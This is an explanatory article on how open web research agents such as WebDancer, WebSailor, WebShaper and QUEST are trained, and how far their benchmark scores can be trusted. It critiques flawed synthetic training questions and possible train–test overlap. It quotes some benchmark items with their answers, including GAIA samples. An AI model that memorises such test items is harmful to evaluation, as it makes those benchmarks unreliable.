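# Open-source web research agents: how WebDancer, WebSailor and their successors are trained and how far their reported scores can be trusted

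## What a web research agent does and how it is tested

A web research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading some of the pages it finds, and repeating this until it can answer. Many papers call such a system a deep research agent. The best-known commercial example is OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025. The tasks range from finding one obscure fact to writing a long report with citations. Unlike a chatbot without search, a research agent is not limited to what it learned in training. A single attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

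The companies behind the proprietary agents have published little about how they trained them. Since May 2025 several groups, first at Alibaba and later at universities and the Allen Institute (Ai2), have released open alternatives. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, while others are fully open, meaning the training data and code are available too. Each release comes with a paper that reports scores on a small number of shared question sets.

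### The loop of thought, action and observation

Most of these agents follow ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), a scheme that Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model first writes a thought, which is free text about what it has found and what is still missing. It then writes an action, which names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. The model cannot browse by itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, reads the action, runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an observation. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

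In this invented example, an agent is asked what year the road bridge by the engineer of the Harlow Point lighthouse opened to traffic. Its run might go like this.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question does not name the engineer, so the name comes first. | Search: "Harlow Point lighthouse engineer" | Ten results. A snippet from a local history society credits the lighthouse to Edith Marrow. |
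| 2 | The snippet breaks off before any mention of a bridge. The full page may list Marrow's other work. | Visit: the society's page. Goal: "other structures Marrow designed" | Summary: Marrow also designed the road bridge over the River Selm. |
| 3 | The bridge still needs a date. | Search: "River Selm road bridge opened" | Ten results. One snippet gives 1931 and another gives 1932. |
| 4 | The dates conflict. The county archive should hold the original record. | Visit: the archive's page. Goal: "date the bridge opened to traffic" | Summary: builders finished the bridge in November 1931, and traffic first crossed in March 1932. |
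| 5 | The question asks about traffic, so the later date counts. | Answer: 1932 | None |

The harness contributes very little here. The model chooses the next query, rechecks a doubtful date and decides when to stop, and training is meant to improve these habits.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, print a real run of much the same shape. The question asks where, according to the US Geological Survey, the fish species from the film *Finding Nemo* had turned up as a non-native before 2020, with the answer in ZIP codes. The agent searched for the species by its scientific name and visited the Survey's page on it, which listed one early record, from a Florida park in July 2018. It then visited the collection record, found no ZIP code there, and searched for the park's address. A snippet supplied 34689, and the agent answered without opening another page. (One thought in the printed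 run concerns penguin populations and evidently belongs to a different question.)

The two tools in these runs, search and visit, are close to standard, and *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes both. Search sends one or more queries to Google and returns ten results for each, with a title, a snippet (a short extract) and an address for every result. Visit takes one or more addresses and a goal for each, which the agent states in words. A service called Jina fetches the text of the page, and a separate language model, the page summariser, extracts whatever is relevant to the goal. The agent receives only this summary. WebDancer and WebSailor both use Qwen-2.5-72B, one of Alibaba's general models, as the summariser.

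Pages are summarised because everything the agent has written and received so far has to fit into its context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), that a model can take in at once. The 100,195 documents that *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) assembled for testing agents average about 5,200 words each, so a dozen raw pages would add more than 60,000 words to the record. Summaries are shorter, but if one leaves out a detail that later turns out to matter, the agent can recover it only by visiting the page again with a better goal. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent open the full document and then use a third tool, find, to locate an exact string inside it.

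The papers describe all this in a common notation. Call the thought at step t τ_t, the action a_t and the observation o_t, and let H_{t−1} stand for the question plus everything up to and including step t−1. The model, in this notation, is a policy π: a rule that assigns probabilities to every possible next thought and action, given the history. At each step the harness draws one of them and runs it,

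(τ_t, a_t) ~ π( · | H_{t−1}),  o_t = E(a_t),

where E is the environment, meaning the search engine, the web and the summariser taken together. The complete record of an attempt is the trajectory,

H_T = (τ_0, a_0, o_0, τ_1, a_1, o_1, …, τ_T, a_T).

The trajectory ends without an observation because the last action, a_T, is the answer. In the bridge example, T is 4. The sign ~ means "sampled from", so the same agent can produce a different trajectory, and a different answer, each time it attempts the same question. Results can also vary because the live web changes between attempts.

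### Two ways to train the policy

Training starts from a base model, an existing language model that may already be able to call tools but does so poorly over long searches. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainers collect trajectories that solve questions correctly, usually from a stronger teacher model, and adjust the base model's parameters to imitate them by assigning high probability to each successive token. Wu and colleagues, like most groups, train only on the thoughts and actions. They leave out the observations because the search engine and the summariser produced that text and the agent will never need to write it. Fine-tuning reliably teaches the format of tool calls and the general pattern of a search, but the Tongyi DeepResearch Team (2025) writes in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* that it tends to yield "mimicry without exploration". The model practises the teacher's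 actions only in situations the teacher reached, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) provides that practice. The model attempts training questions itself, each attempt being a rollout, and receives a reward that depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the bridge question, and three end in the correct answer, 1932, while five end in 1931. The update then makes the text the model wrote in the three successful attempts more probable and the text in the other five less probable. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, there would be nothing to compare, and both WebDancer and WebSailor discard such cases. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, a sensible first search in a failed run is discouraged as much as the careless reading that caused the failure. It takes many questions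 and attempts to separate the useful habits from the rest.

### The tests

Six question sets recur in this literature. All six pair each question with a short reference answer, so that grading comes down to deciding whether the agent's final answer matches it. In most of the papers a second language model, the judge model, makes that decision. The usual headline figure is Pass@1, the share of questions that the agent answers correctly in one attempt:

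Pass@1 = (1/n) · Σ p_i,

where n is the number of questions and p_i is 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 otherwise. Some papers add Pass@3, the share of questions that the agent gets right at least once in three attempts. The gap between the two can be wide. An agent with an independent 20 percent chance on every question would have a Pass@1 of 20 percent and a Pass@3 of about 49 percent.

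GAIA is the oldest of the six. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions meant to be simple in concept for people, if tedious, and hard for machines. Human respondents answered 92 percent of them correctly, and took from about 6 minutes on the simplest to 17 on the most complex. The questions fall into three levels:

- Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps. A sample asks for the actual enrolment, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, of a 2018 clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. The answer is 90.
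- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. The published sample comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content lies from the US federal standard.
- Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. One starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts, asks the agent to identify the smaller figure and that astronaut's training group, and wants the group member with the least time in space, in minutes. The answer is "White; 5876".

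GAIA also covers images, audio and spreadsheets, so papers on web agents mostly use 103 text-only questions from its validation set, whose answers are public. The percentages that Wu and colleagues report for each level are consistent with 39 questions at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3. One question therefore changes the total score by almost one percentage point and the Level 3 score by more than eight.

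Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA for automatic grading by a near-exact match of text, after some normalisation for the type of answer. The normalisation matters because the instructions in the Level 3 question above require commas in large numbers, but the printed reference answer has none. A strictly literal comparison would therefore reject an agent that followed the instructions. The web-agent papers tend to avoid this problem by grading with a judge model. Wu and colleagues used one for both of their main tests, and Li, Zhang and Yin used one throughout their evaluation.

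WebWalkerQA has 680 questions, graded easy, medium or hard, that focus on information several layers deep in a website. The ZIP code search in the *Finding Nemo* run, which went from a species page down to a collection record, is a fair example of the skill it tests. Much the same team produced WebWalkerQA and WebDancer. Jialong Wu and Wenbiao Yin, who led the WebDancer project, are also the first two names on the paper that introduced WebWalkerQA. Papers use different models to grade the answers. *BrowseMaster* (2025), which presents an agent that divides the work between two models, used GPT-4o to grade both WebWalkerQA and GAIA, whereas Wu and colleagues built their judge on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

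Most of the competition centres on BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI with 1,266 questions on entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other subjects. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. OpenAI's researchers also confirmed that the models of the day, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of Deep Research, could not solve them. A question may ask for a person who fits five descriptions. Anyone can check a candidate against all five in a few minutes, but no single description leads to the name. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a question about the architect of the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades. BrowseComp's own questions are harder because their writers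 also make the identifying details vague, so there may be no famous title to start from.

A judge model grades BrowseComp by comparing the agent's answer with the reference. The prompt also asks the agent to state its confidence as a percentage, so researchers can measure how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. Li, Zhang and Yin observe that the vague clues in BrowseComp, and in their own training set, sometimes fit more than one answer, so an agent can satisfy every clue and still lose the point. Running all 1,266 questions is expensive, and many groups use a sample. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a set of 120, half for development and half for validation. Xie and colleagues used 130 questions to compare training stages and the full test for their main results.

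BrowseComp-ZH follows the same idea with its own set of questions in Chinese, so its scores don't directly measure performance on BrowseComp. The cost of search also limited the *BrowseMaster* evaluation to a random sample of 200 questions from each benchmark, and a small specialised grading model, xVerify-9B, judged the answers.

The same grader scored answers to xbench-DeepSearch, which has professionally annotated questions that test deep information retrieval and complex search. Its designers intend its contents to change over time, so the Tongyi DeepResearch Team reports separate results for xbench-DeepSearch and for a version labelled 2510. The two figures are not interchangeable.

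The sixth test, BrowseComp-Plus, uses BrowseComp's questions but replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues built it to measure how much of an agent's score comes from the language model and how much from the search engine, which is impossible to tell when a commercial service searches a web that changes daily. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that support every clue. It failed to supply evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page cited. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that support each clue, searched for replacements where evidence was missing, and approved 830 questions. To make retrieval difficult, the researchers added misleading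 documents from Google searches on fragments of each question. On average, each question has about 76 of these and six documents that hold real evidence.

In the standard set-up, the agent has only a search tool, which returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents per query. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The fixed collection makes runs repeatable and cheap, but the 830 questions include only those for which o3 or a student could find the supporting pages. The most obscure questions in BrowseComp are therefore the most likely to have been dropped.

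All six tests score short, checkable answers. They do not measure how well an agent organises a long report or supports its claims with citations, and Xie and colleagues added tests for those abilities.

### From Deep Research to DR Tulu 2

Open work had already begun when Deep Research appeared. Search-o1, which Xiaoxi Li and colleagues published in January 2025, uses an existing reasoning model, without new training, to write search queries, retrieve documents and answer from them. R1-Searcher, which Huatong Song and colleagues published in March, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when and how to search, without demonstrations. Wu and colleagues argued that systems of this generation had trained on questions too simple for the real web, and they built WebDancer in response. The table lists the main systems with their makers and starting points. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and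 colleagues, describes the latest of them.

| Date | System | Makers | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Search-o1 | Xiaoxi Li and colleagues | Existing models such as QwQ-32B | None |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | OpenAI | Proprietary | RL; details unpublished |
| March 2025 | R1-Searcher | Huatong Song and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B in Wu and colleagues' comparison | RL |
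| May 2025 | WebDancer | Wu and colleagues, Alibaba | Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL |
| July 2025 | WebSailor | Li and colleagues, Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 in four sizes, 3B to 72B | SFT, then RL |
| Autumn 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | Tongyi DeepResearch Team, Alibaba | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mid-training, SFT, RL |
| March 2026 | OpenResearcher | Li and colleagues, Texas A&M, Waterloo and others | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B-Base, from NVIDIA | SFT |
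| May 2026 | QUEST | Xie and colleagues, Ohio State and Amazon | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mid-training, SFT, RL |
| December 2026 | DR Tulu 2 | Chen and colleagues, Ai2 with Waterloo, Washington and Carnegie Mellon | Qwen3.5-4B | RL |

In the names of the base models, 7B or 32B is the number of parameters in billions. The suffix A3B means the model uses only about three billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than its full size suggests. Mid-training is an extra stage before fine-tuning, in which the model learns from large amounts of material related to agent work, such as plans, reasoning steps and summaries of long search histories.

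The fourth column matters as much as the last. Qwen, the model family behind most of these agents, went from version 2.5 to 3.5 over the period, so part of a later agent's advantage may come from a better base model rather than its training recipe. To account for this, Xie and colleagues also applied their recipe to the older Qwen3-30B-A3B so they could compare the result with other open agents of the same size.

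## Writing training questions that are hard enough

Both kinds of training need questions with known answers, either to pick out the trajectories worth imitating or to set the reward. The hardest questions available are in the tests, but GAIA, WebWalkerQA and BrowseComp have only 2,412 between them, which is too few, and any question used for training can no longer be used for testing. A model also learns little from a small set of solved questions. Wu and colleagues, the group behind WebDancer, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 69 correct trajectories for GAIA questions, going through them ten times. When they tested it on the same GAIA set, it scored 37.4 percent.

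Older question sets are large enough but too easy. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain "multi-hop" questions, which require linking two or more facts, such as who directed a named film and where that director was born. Wu and colleagues say most of these questions take two or three steps, and agents already scored above 80 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Li and colleagues, who built WebSailor, say a multi-hop question usually takes one or two rounds of the ReAct loop, while a brute-force search for a BrowseComp answer might take thousands of tool calls.

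People can write harder questions, as OpenAI's trainers did for BrowseComp, but that is slow and expensive for the tens of thousands that training requires. The open projects therefore use language models to write them. Each question has to be hard to search for and still have an answer that is known to be right. These aims conflict because vaguer clues make searching harder but also fit more possible answers.

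### WebDancer's two methods

WebDancer's training questions come from two procedures, CRAWLQA and E2HQA.

CRAWLQA starts from the front pages of informative websites, including Wikipedia, GitHub and a server for scientific preprints. A program follows the links on each front page to its subpages, then the links on those pages. GPT-4o then writes questions of set types from the collected pages, guided by a few examples in its prompt. These include counting questions, multi-hop questions and intersection questions, which ask for something that meets several conditions. Wu and colleagues produced about 60,000 questions this way.

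E2HQA, short for "easy to hard", starts from simple factual questions with one short answer and makes them harder by rewriting. At each round n, a model picks an entity E_n in the question Q_n, such as a person or a product, and searches the web for information C_n about it. The model turns that information into a description R_n, which replaces the name. In slightly tidied notation,

C_n = search(E_n),  R_n = rewrite(C_n),  Q_{n+1} = Q_n with R_n in place of E_n.

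The following example uses facts from a run on a BrowseComp question that Li and colleagues print in full. It concerns Joey Hess, a software developer who recalls on his blog that the first computer he and his father bought together was an Atari 130XE.

| Version | Entity replaced | What the search found | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | None | None | What was the first computer that Joey Hess bought jointly with his father? |
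| Q2 | Joey Hess | He designed Fridge0, a solar-powered refrigerator. | What was the first computer that the designer of Fridge0 bought jointly with his father? |
| Q3 | Fridge0 | It is a chest freezer with a few modifications that runs off-grid, without a battery bank. | What was the first computer that the designer of an off-grid solar refrigerator, made from a chest freezer and needing no batteries, bought jointly with his father? |

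The answer to all three is the Atari 130XE. An agent could answer Q1 with one search, but for Q3 it has to identify the refrigerator, then the designer, then the blog post. The number of rewrites therefore roughly determines the number of steps. Wu and colleagues made about 40,000 questions this way and argue that the questions stay valid because rewriting them never changes the answer.

That holds only if each description fits a single thing. "Fridge0" names one design, but several hobbyists may have turned a chest freezer into a solar refrigerator, and each of them had a first computer. The BrowseComp question narrows the possibilities by adding that its subject enjoys caving, remembers a developers' conference in Edinburgh, and claims to live "in a hole in the map". E2HQA replaces a name with a description without adding clues elsewhere, so every rewrite could make another answer correct.

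### SailorFog-QA

Li and colleagues thought questions of this kind were still too orderly. They sort research questions into three levels.

- Level 1: the model can answer from memory or with one simple search.
- Level 2: the answer takes several steps, but each step leads clearly to the next, as in Q3 above.
- Level 3: the question involves several entities with tangled connections and vague descriptions, so nothing in it shows where to begin.

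WebSailor argues that earlier agents scored near zero on BrowseComp because they had trained only on Levels 1 and 2. Its training set, SailorFog-QA, aims at Level 3. It starts from a graph of facts, in which the points (nodes) are entities and the lines between them (edges) are relationships. A program builds each graph as follows.

1. It takes a rare entity from Wikidata, a free database of facts, using a set of rules to find obscure ones.
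2. It collects information about that entity with the same search and visit tools that the agent uses.
3. It extracts related entities from what it finds, and looks those up too.
4. With some probability it moves on to one of the new entities. Otherwise it goes back to an entity already in the graph and continues from there.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the graph has a set number of edges.

Step 4 matters most because going back to earlier entities creates branches, so one entity may have links in several directions. If the program always moved on to the newest entity, it would produce a chain, which makes a Level 2 question. After building the graph, the program samples a subgraph, a small connected piece of it, and a language model writes a question and answer from that piece. One large graph has many subgraphs, so it can supply many different questions.

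The last step is obfuscation, which replaces exact facts with vague ones. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%". One printed question asks for the name of a scientific chronology of past environmental conditions. The clue is that the chronology ends in the year that a late antique writer of a Christian hymn died, around the middle of the 5th century. The answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D." The path from hymn to writer to the year 450 to the chronology seems short, and it would be easy to follow with the names left in. Without the hymn's title, the writer's name or the exact year, there is almost nothing specific to type into a search engine. Li and colleagues judged from manual trials that a person could not solve such questions in, say, two hours.

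To check the difficulty, they gave two existing models browsing tools and tested them on three sets of questions. The figures are Pass@1 percentages.

| Model | WebDancer's training questions | SailorFog-QA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 90.2 | 47.3 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 9.5 |

SailorFog-QA is clearly harder than WebDancer's set and easier than BrowseComp. The number of tool calls in correct solutions also supports this ranking. More than half of the WebDancer solutions took only two calls, and almost none took more than ten. The WebDancer paper similarly reports an average of 2.3 actions in one of its two fine-tuning sets and 4.6 in the other. Many SailorFog-QA solutions took more than five calls and some took more than twenty, a spread close to BrowseComp's. On the hardest questions, OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 calls.

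Neither measure reflects difficulty alone. The number of calls depends on the agent's habits as well as the question, and an agent that double-checks everything will make more calls. A low pass rate can also mean that the question is faulty, which Li and colleagues concede partly explains theirs.

### Questions with more than one right answer

After inspecting the results by hand, Li and colleagues reported that some SailorFog-QA questions have no unique answer, because more than one answer fits the vague conditions. They do guarantee that the recorded answer satisfies every condition. In the tree-ring question, "around the mid-5th century" could cover twenty years or more. Any chronology that ends in a year when some hymn-writer died would meet the conditions, but only one is recorded as correct.

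A question with more than one valid answer does limited harm in fine-tuning. The judge model rejects a trajectory that reached a different valid answer, and the trainers lose one usable example. In reinforcement learning, the model gets no credit for sound research, and the update makes it less likely to repeat that research. The filter that discards questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail also removes invalid questions, as Wu and colleagues point out. It should work well when the recorded answer is wrong, since no attempt is likely to match it. But a question with two valid answers can get through, because some attempts will reach the recorded answer and others the alternative, and the filter keeps questions with mixed results.

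Even the guarantee is doubtful in places. The July 2025 version of the WebSailor paper prints a sample question about a piece of music. The piece is closely associated with a South American capital, its lyricist later received a local civic honour, and its composer trained at an arts institution in western Colombia. The printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. The mistake may be in the dataset or only in the paper, but the question is one of just two examples chosen to show what the method produces.

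*DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset, has similar trouble. Its creators took 3,000 questions from the older multi-hop sets, extracted their key entities and had a language model build new questions around them at three levels of difficulty, 3,000 at each. Level 1 replaces names with synonyms or close descriptions. Level 2 links three entities and hides one or two of them. Level 3 links five or six entities, requires a fresh search for each link, and allows no proper names, exact dates or exact places. Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's agent, then attempted all 9,000 questions.

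| Level | Average tool calls | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 72.47% |
| 2 | 10.74 | 71.33% |
| 3 | 20.23 | 23.73% |

From Level 1 to Level 2 the number of calls more than doubled while accuracy fell by about one point, so a question that takes more calls is not necessarily harder to get right. Level 1 questions should need only one or two searches, yet a strong agent got more than a quarter of them wrong. Some of those failures probably come from faulty questions or wrong recorded answers. At Level 3 the agent scored below the 43.4 percent that Xie and colleagues, the group behind QUEST, list for it on BrowseComp. An automatic pipeline is unlikely to have written harder valid questions than people who were trying to defeat the best models of their day.

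Wu, He and colleagues gathered the 3,974 questions that the agent failed into a subset called DeepResearch-Hard, which they describe as the most difficult cases. They used 2,200 of them for training and the other 1,774 as a test. Selecting by failure also collects the faulty questions, since an agent will usually fail those too.

Their own sample question shows that a faulty clue can also go unnoticed when the agent answers correctly. The question leads from Mount Sinai to the monastery at its foot, then to the ancient Bible manuscript that a European scholar found there, and asks for the library that now holds part of it. It places the library in a city "once divided during the Cold War", and the recorded answer is Leipzig University Library. That clue is wrong because Leipzig lay wholly within East Germany, and it might have led a more careful agent to search in Berlin, which was divided.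 The agent reached the library through the other clues and reasoned that Leipzig fitted the description, so its answer counted as correct.

### WebShaper: questions as sets

In *WebShaper*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute such faults to the order in which questions are built. In WebDancer and WebSailor, a program gathers information first and a language model then turns it into a question, but the model may misread how the facts fit together. WebShaper, also from Alibaba and published in the same month as WebSailor, sets the question's logical form first and then looks for facts to fill it.

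The form comes from set theory. Let R be a relation, such as "was born in", which consists of pairs like a person and a year. For any set of things V, the knowledge projection R(V) is the set of everything that has the relation R to at least one member of V:

R(V) = {u : (u, v) ∈ R or (v, u) ∈ R, for some v in V}.

If R is "was born in" and V contains only 1980, then R(V) is everyone born in 1980. Two operations combine such sets. A union (∪) widens a condition, as in "played in 2004 or 2005", and an intersection (∩) requires several conditions to hold together. A projection can also contain another projection, which is how a question acquires several steps. The paper's running example asks for players of a certain East German football team:

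T = R_playIn(T₁) ∩ (R_playAt({2004}) ∪ R_playAt({2005})) ∩ R_bornIn(B),

T₁ = R_foundIn({1966}) ∩ R_isA({East German football team}).

Here T₁ is the team, B is a set of birth years and T is the answer. To answer the question, an agent identifies T₁ and then finds the players who meet all the conditions.

The example has several flaws. The team's founding year is 1966 in the question but 1996 in one of the formulas. The question asks for players "born in 90s", while the formula allows any birth year from 1900 to 1999. Nobody born in the 1990s was older than fifteen in the 2004–05 season, so the question as worded would exclude almost any adult team. Tao and colleagues take the club to be Berliner FC Dynamo, but 1. FC Union Berlin also dates its founding to 1966. Set notation can expose this kind of ambiguity, because if T₁ has two members, the answers include a second club's players, but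 someone has to work out the set. Tao and colleagues compare their approach to theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every formal statement. WebShaper has no equivalent checker, and language models both write and judge the formulas.

The more practical contribution is a rule for making questions longer. The method represents each question as a graph whose nodes are the known facts ("constants") and the unknowns ("variables"). Tao and colleagues identify two ways a question can look harder than it is.

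- Redundancy: a fact attached to another known fact adds words but no work. An example is a remark that Dynamo Berlin, already named, is a club from Berlin.
- Shortcut: a known fact attached directly to the answer lets an agent guess the answer from that fact and skip the rest.

The tree-ring question has a shortcut of this sort, because an agent could look for environmental chronologies that end around the year 450 without finding out who wrote the hymn.

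WebShaper avoids both with what it calls layer-wise expansion. An agent called the Expander replaces each known fact at the outer edge of the graph with a smaller question whose answer is that fact. The year 1966 might become "the year England won the men's football World Cup". The final answer stays the same, as in E2HQA, but the expansion reaches every outer fact instead of lengthening a single chain.

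Before accepting a smaller question, the Expander calls the reasoning model QwQ for two checks. In the first, QwQ tries to answer the question without searching. If it succeeds, as it certainly would with the World Cup question, the question is too easy. In the second, QwQ checks only whether the original fact is the right type of answer, not whether it is correct. "The year West Germany won the World Cup" would pass as a replacement for 1966, because both are years. WebShaper relies on later stages to catch such errors, when QwQ attempts each finished question five times and only the trajectories that reach the recorded answer go into training.

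Tao and colleagues tested their questions by fine-tuning three models on 5,000 examples from each of four sources and comparing GAIA scores. "Older sets" are existing single-hop and multi-hop questions, mostly annotated by people. The WebWalkerQA questions come from random walks along web links and are similar to those in CRAWLQA.

| Source of training questions | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
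|---|---|---|---|
| WebWalkerQA | 32.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Older sets | 35.9 | 43.6 | 41.7 |
| E2HQA | 39.8 | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| WebShaper | 43.6 | 45.6 | 53.3 |

WebShaper scores highest in every column. On 103 questions, its lead over the next best source is four questions for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for the larger Qwen model and eight for QwQ. The result for QwQ is fairly convincing, but a lead of one question could easily be chance. With the larger Qwen model, even the older sets come within two questions of WebShaper. The comparison did not include SailorFog-QA. Tao and colleagues also trained on two altered versions of their data, one with questions expanded in ordinary language without the formulas and one with questions expanded in a chain. Both did worse with all three models, so the structure appears to help, even if the formulas are sometimes wrong.

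### QUEST: rubric trees

All the methods so far try to give each question a single short answer, and they sometimes fail. QUEST, by Xie and colleagues, drops this requirement. Each task comes with a rubric tree, a branching list of checkable criteria, and any answer that meets the criteria is acceptable. The idea comes from Mind2Web 2, a web-agent test with tasks written by hand, and Xie and colleagues automated the writing.

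The program picks trending keywords from Google Trends, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the web for material on them, extracts verifiable conditions, and arranges these in a tree. It then phrases the tree as a question, and GPT-5 writes a Python script that scores an answer against it. The prompt specifies that a task should reflect something a person might need. The task should also be laborious because it takes many searches, rather than because the writer has hidden the names, as in BrowseComp.

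Each leaf of the tree is a yes-or-no check, and the leaf scores combine upwards into a total at the root. Two settings control how they combine. If a critical node fails, its parent fails too, while non-critical nodes allow partial credit. If a node's children are sequential, when one fails, all later ones fail too, while parallel children count independently.

Two of the published tasks show the effect. In one, the agent must identify the two US listeria outbreaks of 2024 that caused deaths, give the company and number of deaths for each, and say which was deadlier. Every node is critical, so an answer with one wrong death toll scores zero. In the other, the agent must find three groups of rules that US telecommunications companies have to follow, on backup power, outage reports and notices to emergency call centres. These three groups are non-critical, so an answer that gets backup power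 entirely wrong and the rest right would still earn two-thirds of the marks.

A task can now have several valid answers. Suppose it asks for a concert arena in New York City that holds more than 15,000 people, with a source. The leaves check the location, the capacity and the source, and both Madison Square Garden and the Barclays Center pass. The prompt forbids criteria that name one particular arena when others would do. It also forbids tasks that ask for a complete list, such as every US airport that accepts a digital ID, because nobody could check that the list was complete.

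The same structure covers reports, which have no correct answer at all. The tree for a report always has four main branches: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. The model adds criteria specific to the task under each branch, and weights the branches to suit the question. Insight has the largest weight (0.34) for an analysis of Apple's rumoured folding phone, and comprehensiveness has the largest (also 0.34) for a beginner's guide to an investment index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reference report as well, and a judge model marks the two reports side by side. If J is the weighted total for a report, the score is

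Score = J(agent's report) / (J(agent's report) + J(reference report)).

If an agent's report receives 0.60 and the reference report receives 0.75, the agent's score is 0.44. A score above 0.5 means the agent's report beat the reference. These scores later serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Rubric trees are difficult to write well. Automatic filters kept 5,934 of 17,000 generated tasks with checkable answers and 2,227 of 3,000 report tasks. Xie and colleagues then had people audit a sample of the surviving tasks, which is rare in this literature. For 100 of the checkable tasks, the auditors passed 99 percent of the trees, 99 percent of the questions and 97 percent of the scoring scripts. In a separate comparison, the scripts agreed with human verdicts in 108 of 110 cases, and in both disagreements the script had accepted a wrong answer.

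These figures are encouraging, but the auditors sampled only the fine-tuning data, which consists of tasks that the teacher model had solved. The 864 tasks that it never solved went into reinforcement learning instead, and together with the 5,070 fine-tuning tasks they account for all 5,934 survivors. Faulty tasks should be more common among the unsolved ones, for the same reason as in DeepResearch-Hard. In an earlier check of 50 scripts, before this sorting, annotators found six with errors in the criteria and two that would not run properly. Xie and colleagues attribute the final audit's better result to the removal of poor examples along the way.

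### How far training questions determine test results

QUEST's main finding about training questions concerns how agents perform on types of task they have not practised. Xie and colleagues base it on a comparison of QUEST-30B, the version built on the older Qwen3 model, with two other open agents. Tongyi DeepResearch had trained on synthetic questions with single answers, and OpenResearcher on questions that require searching a fixed collection of stored pages. The table gives results for six of the eight tests, including three that measure broader abilities. Mind2Web 2 requires answers with supporting links, WideSearch requires the agent to collect many separate facts, and DeepResearch Bench grades long reports.

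| Test | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | **43.4** | 26.3 | 37.0 |
| GAIA (text only) | **70.9** | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | **54.8** | 48.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | 14.8 | **28.6** |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | 19.2 | **54.2** |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 35.4 | **45.3** |

Each agent does best on the tests that look most like its training questions. Tongyi DeepResearch leads on questions with one fact to find, OpenResearcher leads on the test that uses stored pages, and QUEST-30B leads when the answer has several parts or is a report. Xie and colleagues conclude that the way the training data is made shapes what an agent can do. The earlier DR Tulu, which was trained to write long reports, is a more extreme case. It scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench, slightly above QUEST-30B, but 1.6 on Mind2Web 2.

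The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the agents also differ in their tools, training stages and handling of long histories, and OpenResearcher starts from a different base model. Tongyi DeepResearch leads on GAIA by only about two questions. The strongest evidence is the comparison between QUEST-30B and Tongyi DeepResearch. Both start from versions of the same Qwen3 model, and Tongyi DeepResearch generated the trajectories used to fine-tune QUEST. QUEST-30B still scores 12 points higher on Mind2Web 2 and 17 points higher on WideSearch, which it would not do if it had simply copied its teacher. Part of that gain must come from the choice of tasks and from the rubrics used to decide which of the teacher's attempts to keep, though Xie and colleagues also had other models add citations and polish the reports.

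Some of the mismatch comes from the tools rather than the questions. Fine-tuning improved QUEST's larger 35-billion-parameter model on every test with checkable answers except BrowseComp-Plus, where it lowered the score. That test allows only a search tool, and the fine-tuned model kept trying to call other tools it had used in training.

Training an agent on hard searches seems to prepare it for easy ones, but it does not teach arithmetic or report writing. Li and colleagues trained WebSailor only on hard questions, then tried it on 200 easy ones from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it beat all the other agents they tested. Its advantage on GAIA was smaller, which they attribute to the many GAIA questions that need calculation, something WebSailor had not practised.

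A high score on a test is weaker evidence of general ability if the training questions resemble that test. The resemblance is sometimes deliberate. Wu, He and colleagues had a language model analyse good examples from BrowseComp-Plus, turned the analysis into rules for writing their training questions, and then used BrowseComp-Plus as one of their tests.

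## Collecting solved examples and fine-tuning on them

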